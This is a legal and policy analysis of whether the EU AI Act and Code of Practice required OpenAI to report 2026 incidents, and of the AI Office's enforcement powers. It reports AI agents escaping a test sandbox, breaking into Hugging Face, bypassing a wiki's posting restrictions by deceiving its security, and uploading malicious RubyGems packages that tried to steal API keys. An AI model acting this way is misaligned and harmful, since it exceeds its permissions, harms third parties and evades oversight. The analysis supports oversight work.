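Nobody died or fell ill. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as actual harm rather than a hazard, though the entry is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The Act requires more than harm to infrastructure. The disruption must be serious *and irreversible*, and the infrastructure must be *critical*. Hugging Face matters a great deal to AI developers, but OpenAI describes intrusion and copying, with no lasting outage.

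The attack may have caused serious harm to property, since the victim had to investigate it and replace credentials. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the monetary harm was limited, though they were writing within weeks of the attack.

The remaining kind of harm is the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, including data protection. According to the OECD entry from the day of OpenAI's announcement, no customer data had been stolen. But according to the August report, agents read private datasets and downloaded a private file from a user's account. Much of this was material for testing AI models, which may contain no personal data. If some of it concerned identifiable people in the EU, the breach would probably qualify as a serious incident, because this kind of harm does not itself have to be serious.

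So OpenAI's commitment under the Code was firmer than its duty under the Act, even leaving aside the argument about testing. The rest of the dispute depends on the breach having caused a listed harm. If it did not, the Act required no report, whichever model was responsible.

### The text of the research exemption

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity concerning AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Such activity must still comply with other EU law, and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

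Other EU law, including data protection law, still applies. HSF Kramer advises that an attack without a human attacker can still be a personal data breach. If the agents had copied personal records, Hugging Face might have had to notify a data protection authority, whatever stage of development the models had reached. But that notice would have come from the victim and would not have gone to the AI Office.

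The Act's rule on real-world testing does not seem to cover the break-in, even though the agents attacked real companies. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. An example would be a firm that tries out a recruitment tool on real applicants before selling it. OpenAI intended its test to have no contact with the outside world, and it would be odd to call the break-in a test of the models for their intended purpose.

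Anthropic's case is less clear, because its models had a live connection from the start. One could argue that the test therefore took place outside a simulated environment, even though Anthropic believed otherwise. But the definition describes a deliberate trial to gather data about a system, and Anthropic had planned a simulation. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, describes the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing as often blurred. A misconfigured test is a good example that the legislators probably did not consider.

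Even if a court decided that an escape ended the research exemption in Article 2(8), the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model and of a provider would still be obstacles to a reporting duty for an unreleased model, because both depend on the model being placed on the market.

### The case that OpenAI had to report

Herbosch and Bastians, writing for the legal publication Lawfare in October, think the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol would explain the difference. OpenAI was already selling that model, so the exemption for testing before a model reaches the market did not apply. The next breach might involve only models that nobody outside the company can use, and the exemption could cover that.

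GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller role does not matter much, because an indirect contribution is enough. Its role was also more than incidental, since its agents ran code on a live server and made private data public.

The wording of Article 55(1)(c), which act legal quotes in full, offers some further support. It requires providers to report serious incidents and does not expressly limit this duty to incidents caused by a model on the market. OpenAI is a provider because of the models it sells, so on a broad reading it would have to report any serious incident in its work, even one caused by an unreleased model. That reading is probably too broad, because the duties in Article 55 concern particular models with systemic risk. Nobody would expect OpenAI to use this route to report an accident with a small speech-recognition program, for example. Still, the mention of "development" in Recital 115 suggests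 that the legislators did not consider that stage irrelevant.

As act legal points out, Commitment 9 of the Code applies across the "entire model lifecycle", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting starts on release day. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models similarly treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as part of the same model's lifecycle, both before and after release. This makes sense for a model that later reaches customers, because a weakness that appears in testing may still be there when the model goes on sale.

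However, both documents only interpret duties that the Act creates. They can explain what a provider of a marketed model has to do during development, but they cannot extend the Act to a model outside its scope.

### The case that it did not

By contrast, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model reaches the market and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models that have already reached it. He based his analysis on a presentation that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August.

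His claim that the gap is structural is convincing. Companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release, as they should, and often remove safeguards to do so. The reporting duty is therefore weakest when a new model's abilities are least familiar and its safeguards may be switched off.

However, his legal conclusion rests on an oversimplified account of the facts. He describes "the affected model" as unreleased, but OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol as a participant in its first announcement. His argument is strong for the research model but doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were already using it and so the testing was not pre-release.

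Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, makes a broader version of the same argument. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped. His argument is persuasive on the ordinary meaning of the words, but it also does not address GPT-5.6 Sol.

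### What the Commission has argued

The Commission has not published a formal interpretation. Its comments to journalists contain at least two theories that are not fully consistent with each other.

In September the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might constitute placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this idea some support, though it sounds strange when the company has not supplied the model to anybody. Under that recital, a provider's purely internal use of its own model is exempt from the duties for models only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. If OpenAI used a research model every day to write the code behind ChatGPT, the Commission might have a reasonable case. A cybersecurity test is much less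 connected to any product, so the Commission would probably have to rely on the breach's effect on people's rights.

A Commission official gave the other theory to Euronews in October, on condition of anonymity. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's summary adds that the incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

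The comparison explains why people want a rule, but it is not itself a rule. We would hold a laboratory responsible for an escaped virus, but not because it had put the virus on sale. The Act's main trigger for model providers is a commercial step by the company, and an accident does not obviously count as one. The theory also depends on where the victims are. If the same agents had attacked a company with no European customers, the AI Office might have had no right to be told, even though the model would have been just as dangerous to Europe.

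Its supporters have a serious argument from the exemption's purpose, since research exemptions are usually written on the assumption that the research stays in the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. A court could therefore decide that attacking a third party's servers is not a testing activity under Article 2(8). OpenAI could answer that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were still trying to complete the test.

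By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This further argument may be the Commission's best option. Article 55 separately requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, so the text supports the argument at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a finding that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly would not settle whether companies must report an escape.

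### If only the released model had been involved

If GPT-5.6 Sol alone had broken into Hugging Face, Küsters's objections would not apply, because OpenAI had already placed that model on the market, and the Commission would not need its theory about escapes. The case would be much the same as if a customer had used the model for the attack, except that OpenAI would have all the logs.

OpenAI would still have one serious argument, that the version in the sandbox was a different model from the one on sale because it was tested without its normal protections. The strength of this argument depends on what OpenAI had changed. Filters and standing instructions are part of the system around a model, so removing them does not change the model itself. OpenAI would have a somewhat better case if it had retrained the model to refuse less often, but the Commission's guidelines would treat even that version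 as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The more serious doubt would be whether GPT-5.6 Sol's agents did enough harm to count as a serious incident under Article 3(49). They did much less damage than the research model's agents, and a few rows of data might not qualify. If GPT-5.6 Sol had done everything the two models did, OpenAI would have had a clear commitment under the Code to report within five days, and probably a legal duty as well.

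The same applies to Anthropic. If any of the three Claude models was already on sale in the EU when it entered an outside organisation's systems, the research exemption would not cover that test, even if the breach resulted from a setup error.

### If only the research model had been involved

If the research model had acted alone, without GPT-5.6 Sol, the best argument for reporting would not apply. The case for reporting would then rest on the Code's lifecycle wording, the reference to "development" in Recital 115 and the Commission's theories about internal use and escape.

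The lifecycle argument would depend heavily on OpenAI's plans. If the model really was "prerelease", its testing was an early stage of a lifecycle that would continue on the market, and a signatory should report a serious breach at that stage. If OpenAI never meant to release it, the testing was not part of any such lifecycle. The model's origins could also matter. If it came from the same large pre-training run as a model on sale, the Commission could treat both as one model under its guidelines. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show that the two came from the same run.

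Under the current text, Küsters is probably right about this version of events. The definitions behind the reporting duty don't cover a model that no customer can use and that its developer doesn't intend to sell. The Commission might persuade a court otherwise, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against filing a report. The Next Web took a similar view of the actual breach, saying that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that carried out most of it.

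This result is awkward because the duty to report the same damage, done by the same agents to the same victim, would depend on whether a less important model was also involved. It would also give companies a reason to describe their models as research prototypes. Arnold and Llerena expect that developers' internal models will often be more capable than the ones they release, and that the gap may grow, so an incident involving only an unreleased model is unlikely to remain hypothetical.

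The reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois would not have been a dependable substitute. Arnold and Llerena conclude that these laws arguably did not cover the breach, because three of their four incident categories require actual harm and the fourth requires, among other things, a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### Ways to close the gap

Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to state how companies should report serious incidents that arise before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares the problem with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. The comparison is a good one, because aircraft manufacturers must report a crash even if the aircraft was not yet for sale.

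Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, also wants the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible. He told MLex that assessing each case separately does not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered escaped models.

Guidance would be quicker than an amendment, and a clear sentence about testing might be enough for the companies that have signed the Code. It would have less effect on companies that haven't signed, such as Meta. Axios reported that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

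## The German wiki and RubyGems incidents

Before reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had already misused a German wiki for programmers and RubyGems, a public registry where developers share Ruby code. Both incidents did much less damage than the Hugging Face breach, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report either. Many future incidents will probably be closer to these two than to a blackout or a death, so it matters how the rules treat such cases.

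### The wiki takeover

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents started using DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that anyone can edit, as a message board, and they continued for about two months. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) explained that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. They got round that restriction, deceived the site's security systems and posted messages, apparently to gather tips for their work. Estimates of the total range from 15,000 edits to 18,000 messages.

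Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the evidence on 4 September, after rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. It called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. According to *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), Reuters had found that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

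How OpenAI classified each problem probably affected whom it told and when. OpenAI says it handled the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident, whereas it published research findings on misalignment. A security team has to ask whom it must notify and how soon, while researchers can usually choose what to publish and wait until they understand it.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September. It explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI published it with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

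### Whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident.

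The Brussels Times' account of the briefing may explain the contradiction. In its version, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say which incident it concerned. Some journalists may have assumed that he meant the wiki when he meant Hugging Face. A wiki report is slightly more likely, because Regnier was speaking about the wiki at the time.

If OpenAI did report the takeover, it may have done more than the law required. Hennis compared the incident with the four harms in the Act's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. That left serious harm to property, which he thought arguable but unlikely. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which interprets the same definition, supports his view. The law firm Taylor Wessing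 (2025) says the draft assesses harm to property partly by how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. The wiki was not very significant, since hardly anyone used it, and its edit history survived.

The Code of Practice does not set a clear deadline either. Its five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and bypassing a wiki's restrictions was arguably a breach, but it is hard to call it a serious one. The Next Web concluded that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline.

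If a deadline did apply, it would have depended on when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, and "weeks" is too vague to establish that date. Under the 15-day limit for serious harm to property, the report would have been due by 6 September if OpenAI found out on 22 August, two weeks before it confirmed the story, and could easily have arrived on time. If OpenAI found out on 8 August, the report would have been due by 23 August. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts, because the Code refers only to the company's awareness. An engineer may notice strange traffic months before an executive hears about it.

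### The RubyGems attack

On 11 May, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems. The next day, a member of the registry's security team announced a "major malicious attack". RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that researchers later put the total at about 2,000 packages.

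Nobody publicly connected the attack to OpenAI until 11 September, when three of the wiki researchers published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026). Their analysis relied entirely on the packages that the agents had left in public. Many had "oai" in their names or author details, and a language model seemed to have written the code. The packages also retrieved similar material to the wiki agents, using similar tricks. Willison (2026), in a post on his programming blog also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this similarity the most convincing clue because OpenAI had already admitted that the wiki agents were its own.

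Many of the packages apparently had a harmless purpose, collecting public data from British government websites, but the agents used harmful methods. They ran their own code through RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages. They also tried to use an unpatched flaw to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let software act on a person's behalf. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the attempt succeeded.

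OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for benign tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. This account is compatible with much of what the researchers found. At Hugging Face, too, the agents broke into another company's systems to finish a task OpenAI had given them.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report. OpenAI may have filed one since without it becoming public, because the Office keeps such reports confidential. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, wrote that the Act required the missing report. That claim is too strong, because it is unclear whether the incident met the Act's definition of a serious incident and whether a deadline had passed.

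The case for a duty to report is still stronger than it was for the wiki. RubyGems had to stop accepting new users for four days, which affected more people than the messages on an abandoned site did. The suspension was reversible, so it would not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure even if a code registry were critical. If the agents had stolen keys and exposed personal data, that might have infringed data-protection obligations. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits reasonably well, since the agents ran code on a third party's servers and tried to steal credentials. As with stolen model weights, however, a signatory could argue that this limit applies only when the breach also causes one of the Act's four harms.

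The public alarm in May did not by itself start the Code's reporting period, because it did not identify OpenAI's models. Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role before September. Willison suggests that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or knew about it and decided not to contact the registry. A third possibility is that OpenAI's staff knew agents were using RubyGems but did not regard this as an attack.

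If OpenAI learned of its role from the researchers on 11 September, a five-day deadline expired on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's story. If it did not establish that the agents were its own until 14 September, that deadline was 19 September. The 15-day deadline would have been 26 September at the earliest. The missing report is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI missed a deadline, unless it knew earlier.

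### Who decides whether an incident is serious

The provider has the logs and makes the first decision about whether to report an incident. RubyGems thought it was under a major attack, but Article 55 gives a victim no say in whether the provider reports. The Commission can disagree with the provider, and the courts can overrule both, but only if someone outside the company learns of the incident.

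OpenAI could also argue that the research exemption applied to the wiki and RubyGems incidents. As The Next Web pointed out, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly said whether the agents on the wiki used models that were already on the market. The researchers believe the RubyGems agents were internal.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms still depend partly on companies' own criteria. For example, companies decide what counts as safe or as a conclusive test, and they do not have to disclose these judgements as decisions. Her argument also applies to incidents. If OpenAI's staff discussed the wiki in July and concluded that the incident was not serious, the AI Office would have no record of that conclusion unless it asked.

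Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since the only incident it had clearly reported was also its worst. That need not mean bad faith. DLA Piper (2025) noted that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and a company's lawyers will tend to choose the reading that commits their client to less. It would help if providers had to keep a short record of the incidents they decided not to report, with their reasons, so that the Office could check a sample.

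### How low the reporting threshold should be

People who want a low reporting threshold mainly want authorities to see warning signs before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems says reporting should help authorities identify harmful patterns and important risks early. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the same argument when it called for a national reporting system, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that "could have caused harm" as incidents, which would cover a failed attempt to steal API keys.

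The OpenAI incidents support this side. OpenAI's agents abused the RubyGems code registry in May and a German wiki from May to July, and broke into Hugging Face in July. Kitts and colleagues also connect RubyGems packages to the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. An official who had read about the first two incidents in June could have asked how agents with limited web access were posting on other people's sites. That might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI would at least have faced the question from someone outside the company.

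Industry groups would rather keep the reporting threshold high. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, told the Commission that incident reporting should focus on serious harms and fit with existing laws. One reason to agree is that if companies had to report every time an agent exceeded its permissions, the AI Office's 145 staff could receive far more reports than they could read, and might miss the important ones. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test, and Anthropic and Alibaba have had similar incidents. It is also unclear how to count incidents, since the wiki takeover could be counted as one or as 18,000.

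Companies also have a legal reason not to send a borderline report, since the Commission could use it against them. Hennis, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), thinks the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing makes such a report "survivable", though he accepts that reporting still has drawbacks.

The most worrying objection to a low reporting threshold is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches because it chose to search its old test logs. If every oddity in those logs had triggered a legal deadline, its lawyers might have preferred a smaller search. A high threshold reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because fewer findings would cause legal trouble.

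These objections apply more strongly to full reports than to short ones. A company could send the nine items in the Code only for serious incidents, and send a brief list of lesser events every month or quarter. The Commission could promise not to fine a company merely because an event was on the list. The Office would then see patterns without investigating each case. Companies could still leave things out, so the Office would need to compare the lists with what outsiders find.

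OpenAI's voluntary framework is a partial version of this, since it covers unexpected behaviour even if nobody was hurt. But OpenAI chooses the cases, and its competitors don't have to adopt a similar framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The document does not say that regulators receive any of this information.

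### What outsiders can and cannot find

People with no access to OpenAI's systems made the wiki and RubyGems incidents public. The publicity also led to quick responses, with OpenAI confirming the wiki takeover within a day of the researchers' report and the Commission answering questions about it two days later.

The Next Web wrote that outside researchers, not OpenAI, had found the wiki breakout. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, also says that OpenAI knew and did not disclose it. So the failure was at least partly a failure to disclose, which better monitoring alone would not have fixed.

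The RubyGems registry noticed the attack within about a day, but outsiders took four months to publish evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. RubyGems knew about the damage but didn't have OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI didn't know about the damage. An official with the registry's complaint and the power to question OpenAI might have linked the attack to its agents much sooner.

Researchers cannot learn everything from public traces. Kitts and colleagues did not have the agents' reasoning during the attack, so they could show what the agents uploaded more easily than why they uploaded it. Both incidents also happened in unusually public places. If the agents had exchanged messages on a private server, there would have been no edit history to search, and the server's owner might never have known whose agents they were.

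This is why a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify what AI companies tell them. Uuk summarised their letter as saying that the most demanding obligations rest on the companies' own declarations. The AI Office could do some of that checking with few resources, by searching software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the models, as the Code already suggests providers do.

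## What the AI Office can do once it knows of an incident

The AI Office can act without an incident report. It can start from a newspaper story, a complaint or its own suspicions, and it has the same powers in each case. But a report does not oblige it to do anything. A national authority that hears of a serious incident with a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days, whereas the articles on model providers mostly say that the Office or the Commission "may" act.

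Those articles let the Office monitor providers, talk to them and evaluate models, while the Commission can demand information, request changes and impose fines. Article 88, which RGPD reproduces, entrusts all this work to the Office but lets the Commission organise itself as it likes. The division therefore mostly affects who has to sign a document, though it could still cause delays in an emergency.

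### Monitoring, complaints and alerts

Under Article 89, the Office may take whatever actions it needs to monitor providers, including checking whether they follow a code of practice they have signed (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The Office can read the news, search public code repositories and ask a company for a meeting, but Article 89 does not by itself oblige the company to answer.

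The Office does much of its monitoring through conversations with providers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues and has held since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. A provider that reports an incident can therefore expect a meeting before a legal demand.

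Article 89 also gives *downstream providers*, the companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain. A firm selling a customer-service tool based on an OpenAI model could complain that OpenAI had hidden an incident. The Office opened a form for these complaints just before its enforcement powers began. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* promises to treat them confidentially.

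The victims of an incident are the people most likely to notice the harm, but the complaints system is weakest for them because they have no equivalent right unless they build on the model. Anyone can use the Office's second form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it accepts only complaints about AI systems and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. RubyGems could not have used it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report the attack on the RubyGems registry. It could still have written to the Office, and an OpenAI employee could have used the separate whistleblower tool.

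The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, may also send the Office a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). The panel does not have to show that the provider broke a rule. At least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so if all 60 seats are filled, an alert needs at least 31 votes. Requiring a majority seems sensible for a considered warning about a dangerous model, but it is a slow way to report that an attack has started.

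After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers once it has informed the AI Board. It can also use them without one.

### Requests for information

If a conversation with the provider does not produce answers, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documentation that providers already have to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider then has to supply the information. Its lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they say.

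After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask for the sandbox logs, the messages in which staff discussed the first alert, and a list of the safeguards that were off. It must link its questions to compliance, so it could not use the article simply to collect facts for hospitals under attack. This limit is probably loose, because providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and most questions about a live incident would also help show whether they had done so.

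Article 91 sets no minimum time for a reply, so in principle the Commission could demand one within a day. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), secondary legislation adopted on 20 July, sets out the details of the procedure. Time limits start to run on the next working day, so the period for answering a request sent on a Friday evening would start on Monday. The provider could also ask for an extension, and the Commission would have to consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

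The same rules mention a faster method, in which a provider shares information through an API in or near real time. The Commission would decide how this works and how long it lasts. During an attack, such a feed could show officials how often the attackers were using a model and whether new safeguards were stopping them. But nobody has to set up a feed in advance, and building a secure connection during an attack would be difficult.

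### Evaluating the model

In an evaluation, the Office or its appointed experts test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this on either of two grounds. The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", or evaluate a model with systemic risk "to investigate systemic risks at Union level", in particular after a qualified alert. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information, so the Office would probably rely on it in an urgent case. On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board. The Board does not have to agree, but the Act sets no deadline for the consultation.

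Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. The European Commission's procedural rules also let it ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the running system. Evaluators can have the same access as the provider's own employees. Where necessary, the Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare its model for them.

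This level of access matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the safeguards that customers get. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account would have tested a model with those safeguards, and might have concluded that it refused to attack anyone.

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It normally finds other experts through an open call, and can keep a standing list to avoid a new selection each time. When it judges an expert's independence, it must take into account any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule does not ban experts with such contracts outright, but it may rule out some of the best candidates, because many people who know how to test the most capable models have probably worked with the companies that make them.

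Before these powers began, the Office depended on companies' goodwill. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Refusing access can now lead to a fine. But an evaluation is better suited to explaining an incident than to stopping one, because it takes time to agree the access, build the tests and interpret the results.

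### Restricting or withdrawing a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the powers that come closest to an emergency brake. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
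- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first of these applies only to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, and not to Article 55, which covers incident reporting. If a provider refused to report an incident, the Commission could send it a request for information or fine it for breaching Article 55, but it could not use this provision to request compliance.

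The second measure requires an evaluation, so the Commission cannot use it on the day it hears of an attack. It also requires a risk at Union level. If someone used a model to help poison one town's water supply, the harm would be terrible, but the Commission would still have to explain why the danger extended beyond that town. It usually could, because the same model would be available everywhere else.

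Withdrawal from the market is the most drastic measure, yet it has the fewest written conditions. On the plain wording, the Commission could request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model or trying mitigation, provided that this was necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably expect strong evidence before it accepted that a company had to remove its main product from the European market. A temporary restriction on one dangerous function would be much easier to justify.

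A provider that ignores a "request" under Article 93 can be fined. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. This may well be the most useful outcome after many incidents, because the provider knows its own model and can often suggest a better fix than an official could.

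None of these measures works well on a model that anyone can download. The provider can take down its own copy, but people who already have the weights can keep running them. The Next Web noted this problem when it described the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in the month before the Office's powers began.

### The provider's rights, and urgent measures

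Providers have procedural rights that normally slow the Commission down. Article 94 gives them the protections in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, with any necessary adaptations (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*). Article 18 requires an authority to state its exact reasons and to give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases involving health, safety or other public interests that the law protects, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

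The European Commission's procedural rules also expressly allow interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission may order them before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent, for example because of a risk of serious damage to health. It needs only "a prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears, on the evidence so far, to have broken the Act.

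So the Commission has an emergency power over models, but it is less clear how well that power would survive a legal challenge. The Act's articles on model providers never mention interim measures. The procedural rules rest on two provisions that let the Commission lay down arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a provider could argue that ordering a model off the market is a new power rather than an arrangement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that Article 94 already allows for urgent action. That answer seems fairly strong for a restriction or withdrawal, but it would be weaker for a measure that Article 93 does not mention.

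It is also unclear what would happen if a provider ignored an interim order. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures. The Commission might avoid the problem by basing its decision on both texts.

The requirement of an apparent infringement may cause more trouble in practice. Suppose criminals found a new way around a model's safeguards, even though the provider had tested the model properly, and the provider reported the attack on time. There might be no apparent infringement, and so no basis for an interim measure, however dangerous the attack was. The Commission would have to rely on Article 93 and the urgency exception, or on the provider's cooperation. Most providers would probably cooperate, because they would not want criminals to keep using their model.

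### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined €15 million. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to fine the start-up that much.

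To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, refused information or supplied misleading information, ignored a measure under Article 93, or denied access to a model. Failing to report a serious incident is a breach of the provider's duties under the Act. The Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice, so signing the Code may help a provider even after an incident.

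Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the Commission's file, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see most of the confidential material. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and court cases can extend it further. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

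### What the Office cannot do

Under the rules for models in Articles 88 to 94, the Office can ask for documents and access, but it cannot search a provider's premises or copy hard drives there. Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model may give it much of the same information, but the provider has to grant that access.

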